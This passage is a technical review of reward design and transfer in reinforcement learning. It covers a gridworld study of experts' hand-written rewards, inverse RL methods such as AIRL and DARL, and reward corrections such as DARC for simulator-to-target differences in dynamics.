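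Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each selected reward, which showed that the largest differences were not due to chance. The table gives the approximate average number of fed steps out of a possible 400,000, with a margin of about 7,600 either way for each figure.

| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |
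| [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] | 99,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| [−1.0, −1.0, 0.0, 1.0] | 60,000 | – | 99,000 |
| [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1] | 13,000 | 94,000 | – |

Performance with the second reward collapses at γ = 0.5, probably because the reward no longer favours the right policy. A hungry agent receives 0.05 more reward when it is also thirsty, so drinking slightly lowers its reward, and only eating later can make up for the loss. At γ = 0.5, food five steps away counts for about 3% of its value, which is rarely enough.

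The fourth reward probably fails at γ = 0.99 for a different reason. Under that reward, staying hungry forever has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. A value table that starts near zero takes much longer to reach −100 than −5, so the agent learns slowly even though the reward favours eating.

The first reward did well at all three discount factors. It equals −0.05 plus 0.55 for each fed step, so it ranks policies exactly as the task metric does, and its only shaping is the small constant that prompts exploration. The initial search ranked it first only at γ = 0.99, but in longer retests it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first at the other two discount factors, partly by luck. At a learning rate of 0.25 instead of 0.05, however, it averaged about 54,000, against 77,000 for the best reward at that rate. Changing the learning rate cannot alter which policy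 a reward favours, so this reversal came entirely from how well each reward guides learning.

Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks (DDQN, PPO and A2C). They used 107 rewards that people had written in the study described below, all of which favoured the right policy in easy layouts. The correlation was highest between PPO and A2C, at 0.25. Correlations for the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and with only 107 rewards, none of these is clearly different from zero.

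In the most extreme case, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. When Booth and colleagues ran that comparison another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The original gap was nearly twice as large because they had selected the most extreme case, but DDQN still scored about nine times as high as A2C. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the task metric without shaping.

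These comparisons show that a reward can be tuned to a learner, which matters for transfer because engineers often change the learner and the environment together. None of them changed the physics, so they do not measure how much the rankings would change if the learner stayed the same and the floor became slippery.

### Thirty experts and a change of layout

For the human part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each was asked to design a reward that would work wherever the food and water were, and had an hour to choose the reward, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 used a 6 × 6 grid. Many of them struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

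Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, using the discount factor the expert had chosen. They counted the reward as valid in a layout if this policy kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for the task metric. The computation involves no trial-and-error learning, so a failure means that the reward and discount together favour the wrong policy.

| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Still valid in opposite corners |
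|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

This is the only part of the study that tests a reward in a changed environment. The agent's state includes its own position but not the position of the food, so moving the food changes T. For example, eating in a given corner works in one layout but not in another. The change is mild, since the rules of movement, hunger and thirst stay the same, but it caused 11 of the 25 rewards that worked in the easy layouts to fail.

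The experts had little chance to notice this because each training run drew its layout at random, and 8 of the 12 possible layouts were easy ones, with food and water in adjacent corners. An expert who trained an agent only once with a given reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of testing it on an easy layout.

### Why distance breaks P23's reward

Participant P23 submitted the rewards [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. These look sensible, since being fed and not thirsty earns the most, being hungry and thirsty earns the least, and the other two states fall in between. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, where walls force a detour.

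An agent that stays by the water and drinks on every step is always hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.5 per step. Comparing the reward for each step of a trip to the food with this 0.5 shows whether the trip is worth more (ignoring discounting, for simplicity).

1. Walking to the food costs nothing as long as the agent isn't thirsty, because it still earns 0.5 per step.
2. Once there, it eats until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average. On nine of them it ends up fed and not thirsty and earns 1.0, a gain of 0.5 each. On the tenth it is fed but thirsty and earns 0.5, so the total gain is 4.5.
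3. It then walks back hungry and thirsty at −0.05 per step, a loss of 0.55 each. The loss is 1.65 over 3 steps and 4.95 over 9.

A trip that reaches the food in time therefore gains 2.85 in the near layout and loses 0.45 in the far one. Thirst sometimes returns on the way and forces the agent to turn back, so it reaches the food in time on 73% of 3-step trips but only 39% of 9-step trips. Counting these failures, the average trip gains about 1.6 in the near layout and loses about 2.0 in the far one. The best policy under this reward is to go back and forth between the water and the food when the food is near, and to stay by the water, permanently hungry, when it is far.

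The task metric has no such threshold. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], an agent that sits by the water gets no reward, so walking to food is better if there is any chance of eating. The reward that Singh and colleagues found is also safe over these distances. Its bonus for eating is about the same size as P23's, but its thirst penalty is 0.04 instead of 0.55, so walking nine steps while thirsty reduces the total reward by only 0.36.

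P23 understood the problem, remarking during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". However, P23 still submitted a reward that is positive in that state.

### Scoring states one at a time

Most of the experts designed their rewards by asking how good each state was. In 25 of the 30 sessions, the expert said, in effect, that the best state should get the highest number, the worst state the lowest, and the rest something in between. P28 gave one of the in-between states "some arbitrary small value". Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits each state.

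Booth and colleagues identify scoring states in isolation as the main cause of invalid rewards. Because rewards add up, a mediocre state that the agent can occupy indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that it occupies only briefly and loses reward to reach. How long the agent can stay in each state, and how much reward it loses moving between states, depend on the environment's dynamics. A designer who ignores the dynamics may get the right behaviour in one environment only because the distances there happen to be short.

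The experts also shaped their rewards more than they needed to. Every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped task metric, yet 97% of the experts added shaping. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted an expert's final choice as overfit if a reward the expert had rejected beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps, or four per episode, on at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 experts they could assess (68%) had overfit. P20, for example, rejected [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, in favour of [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is similar in shape but many times larger, and its size may be why DDQN scored so low with it.

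The 68% figure is weaker evidence than the layout result. Booth and colleagues did not use each expert's own algorithm and settings, so they did not confirm that the chosen reward was better under those conditions, as their formal definition requires. A rejected reward also needed to win on only one of three algorithms, which made a win by chance more likely. When they compared averages over all three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.

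### How common the practice is

Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners from two universities and the research divisions of two large companies, who had all designed a reward in the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Half had been working on a robotics task. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and 15 by plotting a performance measure. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. The sample is small, but the answers match those of the autonomous-driving teams mentioned earlier.

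Fifteen of the 24 had started from a reward that someone else had written. People therefore reuse rewards across projects, and each new user starts with choices that suited a different learner and environment.

Reading a reward is a poor way to spot such problems. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards from the collection published by Booth and colleagues, and asked which would train the better agent. Working from the numbers alone, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of 12 recorded runs matched an expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The expert was simulated by ranking the runs with the task metric, so the study did not test the effect of a real expert's mistakes.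 Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs recorded in a narrow range of situations can hide faults that appear in other situations. For example, the fault in P23's reward appears only when the food is far away.

### Beyond one gridworld

Hungry Thirsty has only a few dozen positions and four reward values, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that other domains need study. Later work has tested parts of their result in larger domains. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated lunar lander with PPO, varying one reward weight and one algorithm setting at a time over a grid of 100 × 100 values. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the algorithm's settings, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilt hardly changed. Some weights gave poor results at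 every setting. The best reward weights therefore depend on the learner outside the gridworld too, but the dependence varies by term and is weaker than correlations near zero would suggest.

Dierkes and colleagues also compared tuning the reward and the algorithm's settings separately with tuning them together. With the algorithm SAC, a simulated humanoid scored 3,273 for distance walked under the default choices. Tuning only the settings raised the score to 4,881, tuning only the reward weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. On a simpler four-legged body, tuning both was no better than tuning the settings alone. These experiments also kept the physics fixed, but they complicate any test of transfer, because if a reward does poorly in a new environment with the old settings, the cause may be a mismatch between the reward and the settings that retuning would fix.

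In robotics, the environment is more likely to change than the learning algorithm. Park and colleagues observe that roboticists usually leave the algorithm near its defaults and focus on tuning the reward and other parts of the training environment. They propose splitting sample environments into two sets, one to guide this tuning and one used only for evaluation. In Hungry Thirsty, including a few opposite-corner layouts in the evaluation set would have revealed the flaw in P23's reward.

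Rules of thumb for designing rewards can also fail to carry over. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 refinements to automated versions of the trial-and-error loop on nine tasks, and only four of the refinements clearly helped. However, two recipes built from simple refinements and tuned on just four tasks also did well on tasks not used in development.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes closer to testing reward transfer, because it used an automatically discovered reward to train new agents on a gridworld task outside the search. Four of 20 agents solved the task with that reward, compared with none of 20 for each of three generic alternatives. All 20 solved it with an earlier reward that specified which events mattered in the task. The discovered reward was therefore still somewhat useful in a new setting, but much less so than a reward that included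 knowledge of the task. The comparison covers only one held-out task, and both the task and the environment changed, so it cannot isolate the effect of new dynamics.

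## Learned rewards reused in a changed environment

A designer who struggles to write a reward can demonstrate the task instead and let an algorithm infer the reward. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses recordings of the states an expert passed through and the action it took in each. Copying those actions directly is simpler, but the resulting policy suits only the expert's environment. A learned reward could transfer better, since a new agent can train on it after the environment changes. Researchers in this field therefore often test reward transfer directly, which is rare for hand-written rewards.

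### What demonstrations leave open

The usual model of an expert allows for mistakes but makes costly ones unlikely:

π_E(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a) − V*(s))

Here V* is a smoothed version of the best available value that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the exponent is the action's advantage. Unlimited demonstrations would reveal the exact probabilities, and therefore the exact advantages, but nothing more about the reward. A potential-based shaping term doesn't change any advantage in the expert's environment, so the demonstrations fit the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well.

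In the bridge example, the agent's only choice is at the fork, where the simulated bridge is worth 0.9 points more than the road. An expert that follows the formula takes the bridge 71% of the time. This behaviour can be explained by the true reward of 10 points at the goal, by the table of stored advantages, or by a reward of 0.9 for stepping onto the bridge and nothing for reaching the goal. Once the bridge collapses half the time, only the true reward leads a retrained agent to the road.

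### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The method that Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2017, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the current policy. Its form is fixed except for a learned function f:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

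Training repeats four steps.

1. The current policy π acts in the environment, and the program records what happens.
2. The discriminator trains on these steps and the expert's, adjusting f to tell them apart.
3. The program assigns each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s).
4. The policy trains on this reward, which makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's.

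The −log π term rewards the policy for being unpredictable, which fits the model of an expert that sometimes errs. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator does no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f = π_E(a | s), which makes f the expert's advantage function. An unrestricted f therefore has the same fault as the stored table in the bridge example.

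To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues built f from two learned functions:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward that new agents will use, and h is a potential meant to absorb the shaping. If the true reward r depends only on the state and each action has a single outcome, the expert's advantage has the same form, r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

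g(s) − r(s) + V*(s) − h(s) = γ[V*(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side depends only on s, so the right side must be the same for every state that s can lead to. If V* − h is the same in all states, then h is V* plus a constant, and g is the true reward plus a constant. The experimenter can then discard h and train new agents on g.

### When a state-only reward transfers

In symbols, a disentangled reward r′ satisfies this equation for every T considered, where r is the true reward and π* the best policy:

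π*(r′, T) = π*(r, T)

Fu and colleagues state two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state. First, a state-only reward that yields the optimal policy in one suitable environment is disentangled for all dynamics. Second, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

An environment is suitable if it satisfies the decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in a single step. Links chain together, so if A is linked to B and B is linked to C, then A is linked to C. The condition requires every pair of states to be linked, directly or through a chain, which forces V* − h to be constant across all states.

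A chessboard shows what can go wrong when the condition fails. An agent must move to a neighbouring square on every step and cannot move diagonally. White squares lead only to black ones and vice versa, so no chain links the two colours. A learned reward could include a bonus for white squares and still fit the expert's behaviour, because every policy spends alternate steps on white. If the new environment lets the agent stand still, it may stay on a white square forever to collect the bonus. Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can stay put in every state and can get from any state to any other. The bridge example also fails the condition, which is why the reward of 0.9 for stepping onto the bridge can mislead even if it depends only on the state.

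The argument for the second theorem uses three states. From S, action a leads to state A, where the true reward is +1, and action b leads to B, where it is −1. The agent then returns to S and chooses again. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same best policy. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b to A, an agent maximising this second reward still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 every round.

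The example covers rewards that depend on the action, but the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state. Its claim is too strong for those, because potential-based shaping that uses the state actually reached is not state-only, yet it is safe under all dynamics, as explained earlier.

### Random problems, a maze and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which the agent earned 1 point for taking any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its learned reward could depend only on the state, but it learned a shaped reward when the reward could also depend on the action.

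They then tested transfer in two continuous simulations. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The expert went left around a wall, but in the test environment the only way around was on the right. In the second, the expert was a four-legged "ant" trained to run forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment and scored it with the true reward. They also tested a policy copied from the expert with GAIL, an imitation method, without retraining it. The table gives averages over five runs, where higher is better.

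| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, retraining on the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between the copied policy and one trained on the true reward. Retraining on the state-and-action reward was no better than copying, because that reward still encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, while the alternatives did not move forward at all, but this closed only about half the gap. The damaged body and the learning algorithm can't explain the shortfall, because the agent with the true reward had both. The learned reward may have favoured a slower gait or failed to guide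 the agent to a faster one, and Fu and colleagues do not report the comparison that would show which.

Restricting a reward to states was also not enough for transfer. With a state-only reward, an older method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories still scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, probably because it had learned poorly in the original environment.

### When the true reward depends on actions

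Many true rewards depend on actions as well as states. The walking reward described earlier, for example, penalizes torque and jerky commands, and no function of position and speed can fully replace those penalties. Restricting the learned reward to states can lower scores even when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' ordinary imitation tests, the state-only version scored 892 on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while the version that could use actions scored 1,840. The gap was smaller on the undamaged ant, at 1,089 against 1,239.

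Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, allow the reward to depend on actions but try to keep the old dynamics out of it. A reward based on the state and action can contain shaping only if it implicitly predicts the next state. Their method, DARL, therefore compresses the state and action separately, gives the discriminator only the compressed versions, and penalises any information in them about the next state during training. The penalty needs careful tuning because removing information about the next state may also remove information about how well the agent is doing. Luo and colleagues found that too small a penalty left the old dynamics in the reward, while too large a penalty removed useful information.

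### Rewards tied to the policy that trained them

Luo and colleagues also identify a problem that arises even if the dynamics stay the same. The discriminator always trains against the current policy, which is nearly as good as the expert by the end of training. By then, the discriminator may have lost its ability to assess bad behaviour. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, so the final discriminator is poorly suited to training it. To check this, they saved discriminators throughout a GAIL run on the half-cheetah and applied them to data from a separate agent as it improved. The late discriminators gave the agent's worst behaviour higher rewards than its best.

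Fu and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem and trained their discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. DARL goes further by saving a discriminator every five rounds of a 500-round run and averaging the rewards from all the saved discriminators.

The transfer tests used four simulated bodies under 20 values of gravity, from about half to nearly twice the Earth's. Luo and colleagues measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. They agreed 91% to 94% of the time for DARL and 29% to 61% for state-only AIRL. Agents trained with DARL's reward also came close to the returns of agents trained with the true reward. The agreement figures probably exaggerate the difference, because each reward was tested on the policies it had produced. If an agent learns nothing from a reward, its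 policy changes almost at random, and agreement is likely to be near 50% for that reason alone.

In a further test on the half-cheetah, the reward used the saved discriminators but no penalty on information about the next state. A new agent could learn from this reward under the original gravity but learned nothing from it under changed gravity. Averaging discriminators therefore helped with the dependence on the policy but did not remove the dependence on the dynamics.

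*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure as overfitting to the demonstrations. Under the standard objective, the learned reward fits the states the expert visited but gives little useful guidance in other states, where agents tend to end up when the dynamics change. The paper instead proposes judging a reward by whether a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations.

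### Chance and the rank condition

The decomposability condition is hard to check in a large environment. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it too restrictive and propose a replacement. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, averaged over its actions, and let |S| be the number of states. Their condition, for a discount factor close to 1, is

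rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The condition requires it to be as high as possible, which is less than |S| because the probabilities in each row of P add up to 1. In effect, the expert's behaviour must not divide the environment into separate regions that the expert can't leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that a random P drawn from a broad distribution almost certainly meets the condition when there are many states. They conclude that the dynamics are rarely the cause of poor transfer.

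An extreme example shows that neither condition is sufficient when outcomes are random. Suppose every action in every state sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random. Every state can lead to every other, so decomposability holds, and P − I has rank |S| − 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert has no reason to prefer any action. It behaves the same way whatever the reward is, so no algorithm can recover the reward from its behaviour. Fu and colleagues' proof requires all the states that can follow s to have the same potential, but with random outcomes only the average potential after each action has to match. Their separate theorem on exact recovery by AIRL does assume that each action has one outcome. Zhang and colleagues' proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the information that differences between actions give about the reward.

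Their experiments are more persuasive than the condition. They repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests, added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long, and varied the learning algorithm at each stage. The best combination learned the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh data from the current policy, and trained the new agent with SAC, which reuses old data. It performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Using PPO for both stages gave competitive results in the original maze test but was clearly worse than PPO followed by SAC across the full set. These two combinations learned the reward the same way and differed only in the algorithm that trained the new agent, so at least some apparent failures of reward transfer are caused by that algorithm rather than by the reward.

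### Experts in more than one environment

Watching experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity without restricting the reward to states. Taking the logarithm of the expert formula gives one expression for the reward in each environment:

r(s, a) = log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γE_(T₁)[V₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γE_(T₂)[V₂(s′)]

The demonstrations supply π₁ and π₂, while the values V₁ and V₂ are unknown. Because both lines describe the same reward, subtracting one from the other gives an equation for every state and action, with only two unknowns per state. If the two environments are the same, the equations add nothing. If they differ enough, the reward is determined up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed when this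 holds and pointed out that one expert adapting to an environment that changes over time would serve as well as two experts.

When demonstrations are limited, it matters how much the changed environment differs from the simulator. In the simulator, the expert takes the bridge 71% of the time. An expert with the true reward takes it 61% of the time if the bridge fails 5% of the time, and only 3% if it fails half the time. An expert with the rival reward, 0.9 for stepping onto the bridge, takes it 71% of the time in every case. A few demonstrations would rule out the rival reward if the bridge failed half the time, but many would be needed if it failed 5% of the time.

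Exact recovery is therefore unrealistic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward ε-transferable if its best policy achieves a true return within ε of the best possible under every set of dynamics considered. Under this definition, a reward can transfer well to similar environments and badly to very different ones.

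Luo and colleagues object that experimenters can rarely change an environment and then collect new expert data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that changing the environment is often easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's mass or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method tracks which aspects of the reward the demonstrations have already determined, then chooses the environment where the next demonstration is likely to reveal the most about the rest.

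The test used random problems with 20 states, ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. In one version, the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. The table shows each method's worst loss of true return, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments not used in training.

| Source of the demonstrations | Use | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
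|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | Learn a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment | Copy the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Ten environments in turn | Learn a reward | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Ten environments, chosen for information | Learn a reward | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one training environment, learning a reward worked worse than copying the expert, so the supposed advantage of rewards over policies depended on having varied data. When the ten environments differed to a similar degree, learning from all of them produced nearly all the improvement, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered much more when the differences were uneven, because cycling through the environments wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

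On a set of 100 random mazes, the method was as accurate with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no square it can reach is worth more than another. This would help rule out stray bonuses like the one for white squares.

Villin and colleagues prove that the error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, after an initial period of cycling through the environments. The method usually did better in their tests without that period, but the proof doesn't cover this version. A second source of error arises when an aspect of the reward that no training environment revealed becomes important in a new environment. More demonstrations from the same training environments don't reduce this error.

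### Errors carried into the new environment

Even a reward of the right form contains estimation errors, and new dynamics can magnify them. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling these errors. The obvious method estimates the reward from the expert's environment, then treats it as exact when finding a policy for the new environment. The paper's alternative fits both environments together, which cancels the largest effect of any error left from fitting the first.

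They tested both methods on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, and changed how patients responded in the new environment. With the smallest set of expert data, fitting the two together cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss in the policy's actual performance fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, so large errors in the values may have little effect on its choices. Accurate values are therefore weak evidence that a transferred reward will produce better behaviour.

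Hao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of giving no treatment in every state and measuring the other treatments against it. If the assumed values are wrong, they recover a shaped version of the true reward. That version may favour the wrong treatments once patients respond differently, even if the estimate is precise.

### Meta-learned rewards

Meta-learning uses experience from many tasks to make learning a new one easier. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents a method that trains on demonstrations of many related tasks and can then infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. In some tests, the dynamics changed after that demonstration but the goal stayed the same, so the agent had to reach the goal by other means.

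A reward can also be meta-learned without an expert. Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce an intrinsic reward, which the agent receives in addition to or instead of the task reward. They adjusted the network so that agents learning from its reward did well on the task over their whole lifetimes. This automates the search that Singh, Lewis and Barto defined in 2009. When Zheng and colleagues changed what the movement actions did in gridworld tests, new agents could still learn from the reward. Methods that transferred a policy did badly, because the policy had learned which actions to take and those actions now had different effects. Remapping the controls is a limited change, however, since the layout and the goals can stay the same.

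### Simulated environments and simulated experts

All these experiments reused the learned reward in a modified simulation, and none retrained a physical robot on it. The researchers chose each change, whether a moved wall, a shorter leg or stronger gravity, and kept the rest of the simulator the same, whereas the real world differs from a simulator in many ways at once.

The experts were usually simulated as well. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward, and Villin and colleagues generated demonstrations from the same formula that their algorithm assumes. They could score the results because they knew the true reward, which is unknown when a person gives the demonstrations. A human operator makes mistakes that the formula doesn't describe. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to such experts, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short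 of the best policy.

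## Methods that adjust the reward for a difference in dynamics

A learned reward helps in a new environment only if an agent can retrain there, which is often impractical on a physical robot. Another approach is to keep the training in the simulator but change the reward, so that the resulting behaviour also works in the target environment, where the agent will finally act. The three methods below differ mainly in what they need from the target. DARC needs recordings of individual steps, GERS needs only total scores, and inverse reward design uses only the training environment to infer what the designer wanted.

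### Penalising steps that the target would not produce

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an agent for simulated steps that would be unlikely in the target. Their method is called DARC, short for domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers. They start from the behaviour they would like to see in the target, where the probability of a trajectory τ should rise exponentially with its reward:

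p(τ) ∝ p₁(s₁) ∏ p_target(s′ | s, a) · exp(Σ r)

In the simulator, which they call the source, a policy π produces trajectories with probability

q(τ) = p₁(s₁) ∏ p_source(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

DARC looks for the policy that brings q closest to p, measured by the average of log q − log p over simulated trajectories. The terms for the starting state cancel, so the policy should maximise

E_q[ Σ ( r + log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a) − log π(a | s) ) ]

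The last term rewards unpredictable behaviour, as in AIRL. The two terms before it form the correction, Δr, which is zero where the two environments agree and negative for steps that are more likely in the simulator.

Modelling a robot's transition probabilities is hard, so DARC estimates their ratio with two classifiers that guess whether a step came from the target or the source. One receives s, a and s′, and the other only s and a. Bayes' rule then gives

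Δr = log [P(target | s, a, s′) / P(source | s, a, s′)] − log [P(target | s, a) / P(source | s, a)]

Without the subtraction, a state that the agent simply visits more often in the simulator would look like a difference in dynamics.

In the earlier example, the bridge always holds in simulation but only half the time in reality. If the data contain 1,000 simulated attempts to cross and 100 real ones, then all the simulated attempts reach the goal, but only 50 of the real ones do. Before the outcome is known, the odds that an attempt was real are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. For an attempt that reached the goal, they are 50 to 1,000, or 0.05. The correction for a successful crossing is therefore log 0.05 − log 0.1 = log 0.5, or about −0.69.

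This penalty is too small to change the agent's choice. Discounting reduces it to 0.62, so the bridge's return is 9 − 0.62 = 8.38, which is still higher than the road's 8.1. Falls into the river don't add to the penalty because they never happen in the simulator. DARC assumes that every step possible in the target is also possible in the source, and the bridge violates this assumption. Satisfying it would not help much, because if the simulated bridge failed 1% of the time, its corrected return would still be 8.34.

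The correction depends on how unlikely a step is, not on how bad a failure would be. Weighting the correction can partly compensate for this. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) multiply it by a factor β in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. They set β to 10 and note that DARC corresponds to β = 1. The table gives the bridge route's return in the simulator under each weight, next to its return in reality. The road's return is 8.1 throughout.

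| How often the real bridge holds | True return | Corrected return, β = 1 | Corrected return, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.91 | 8.99 | 8.91 |
| 90% | 8.10 | 8.91 | 8.05 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 8.38 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 6.93 | −11.72 |

The road is better whenever the real bridge holds less than 90% of the time. With β = 1, the agent switches to the road only when the bridge holds less than 37% of the time. With β = 10, it switches at about 90%, but only because a fall in this example happens to lose 10 points. No single weight suits a task where some failures lose more points than others. A large weight also magnifies the penalty for harmless differences. If the real road splashed mud on the robot half the time and the simulated road never did, a clean trip along the road would get the same penalty as a safe crossing of the bridge.

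The corrected reward is also meant only for training in the simulator. In the target environment, the correction is positive on average wherever the dynamics differ from the simulator's, so an agent trained there on the corrected reward would earn a bonus for seeking out those differences.

### Disabled joints and a real quadruped

DARC is better suited to steps that are impossible in the target, which it penalizes very heavily. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it mostly on such cases. In three tasks, a robot arm, a half-cheetah and an ant had every joint working in the source but one joint disabled in the target. In a fourth, a half-cheetah could earn reward by running forwards or backwards, but in the target there was an obstacle behind it.

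On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final score of an agent trained directly in the target, with only a fifth to a tenth as many steps in the target. Agents trained in the source on the unadjusted reward did considerably worse. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the source agent's training in the target, did about as well as DARC on the arm and the disabled half-cheetah, so the results on those two tasks are not evidence that adjusting the reward was necessary.

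To test the mechanism directly on the arm, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the correction for the first 100,000 steps but left it out of the reward. The correction grew steadily more negative as the agent learned to use the joint that would not work in the target environment. Once they added it to the reward, it rose, and after about a million steps it was close to zero because the agent had found a way to do the task that looked the same in both environments.

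The correction can also account for different rules about when an episode ends. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, but target episodes ended when the humanoid fell. With DARC, it learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, because the correction penalized lying on the floor while the episode continued, which was possible only in the source.

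Liu and colleagues tried the same correction on a physical robot. Their method, DARS, also has no task reward. It rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer could tell apart, and the correction steers it towards skills that also work in the target. They disabled the left hind leg of a real four-legged robot but not that of the simulated robot. With DARS, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards after 3 hours of real-world interaction, and to keep its balance after 1 hour, including time for resetting it by hand. Fine-tuning took more than 6 hours and 4 hours respectively, and training only on the real robot took more than 6 hours for each. However, the ordinary reality gap consists of many small differences rather than a single large, deliberate one like a disabled leg.

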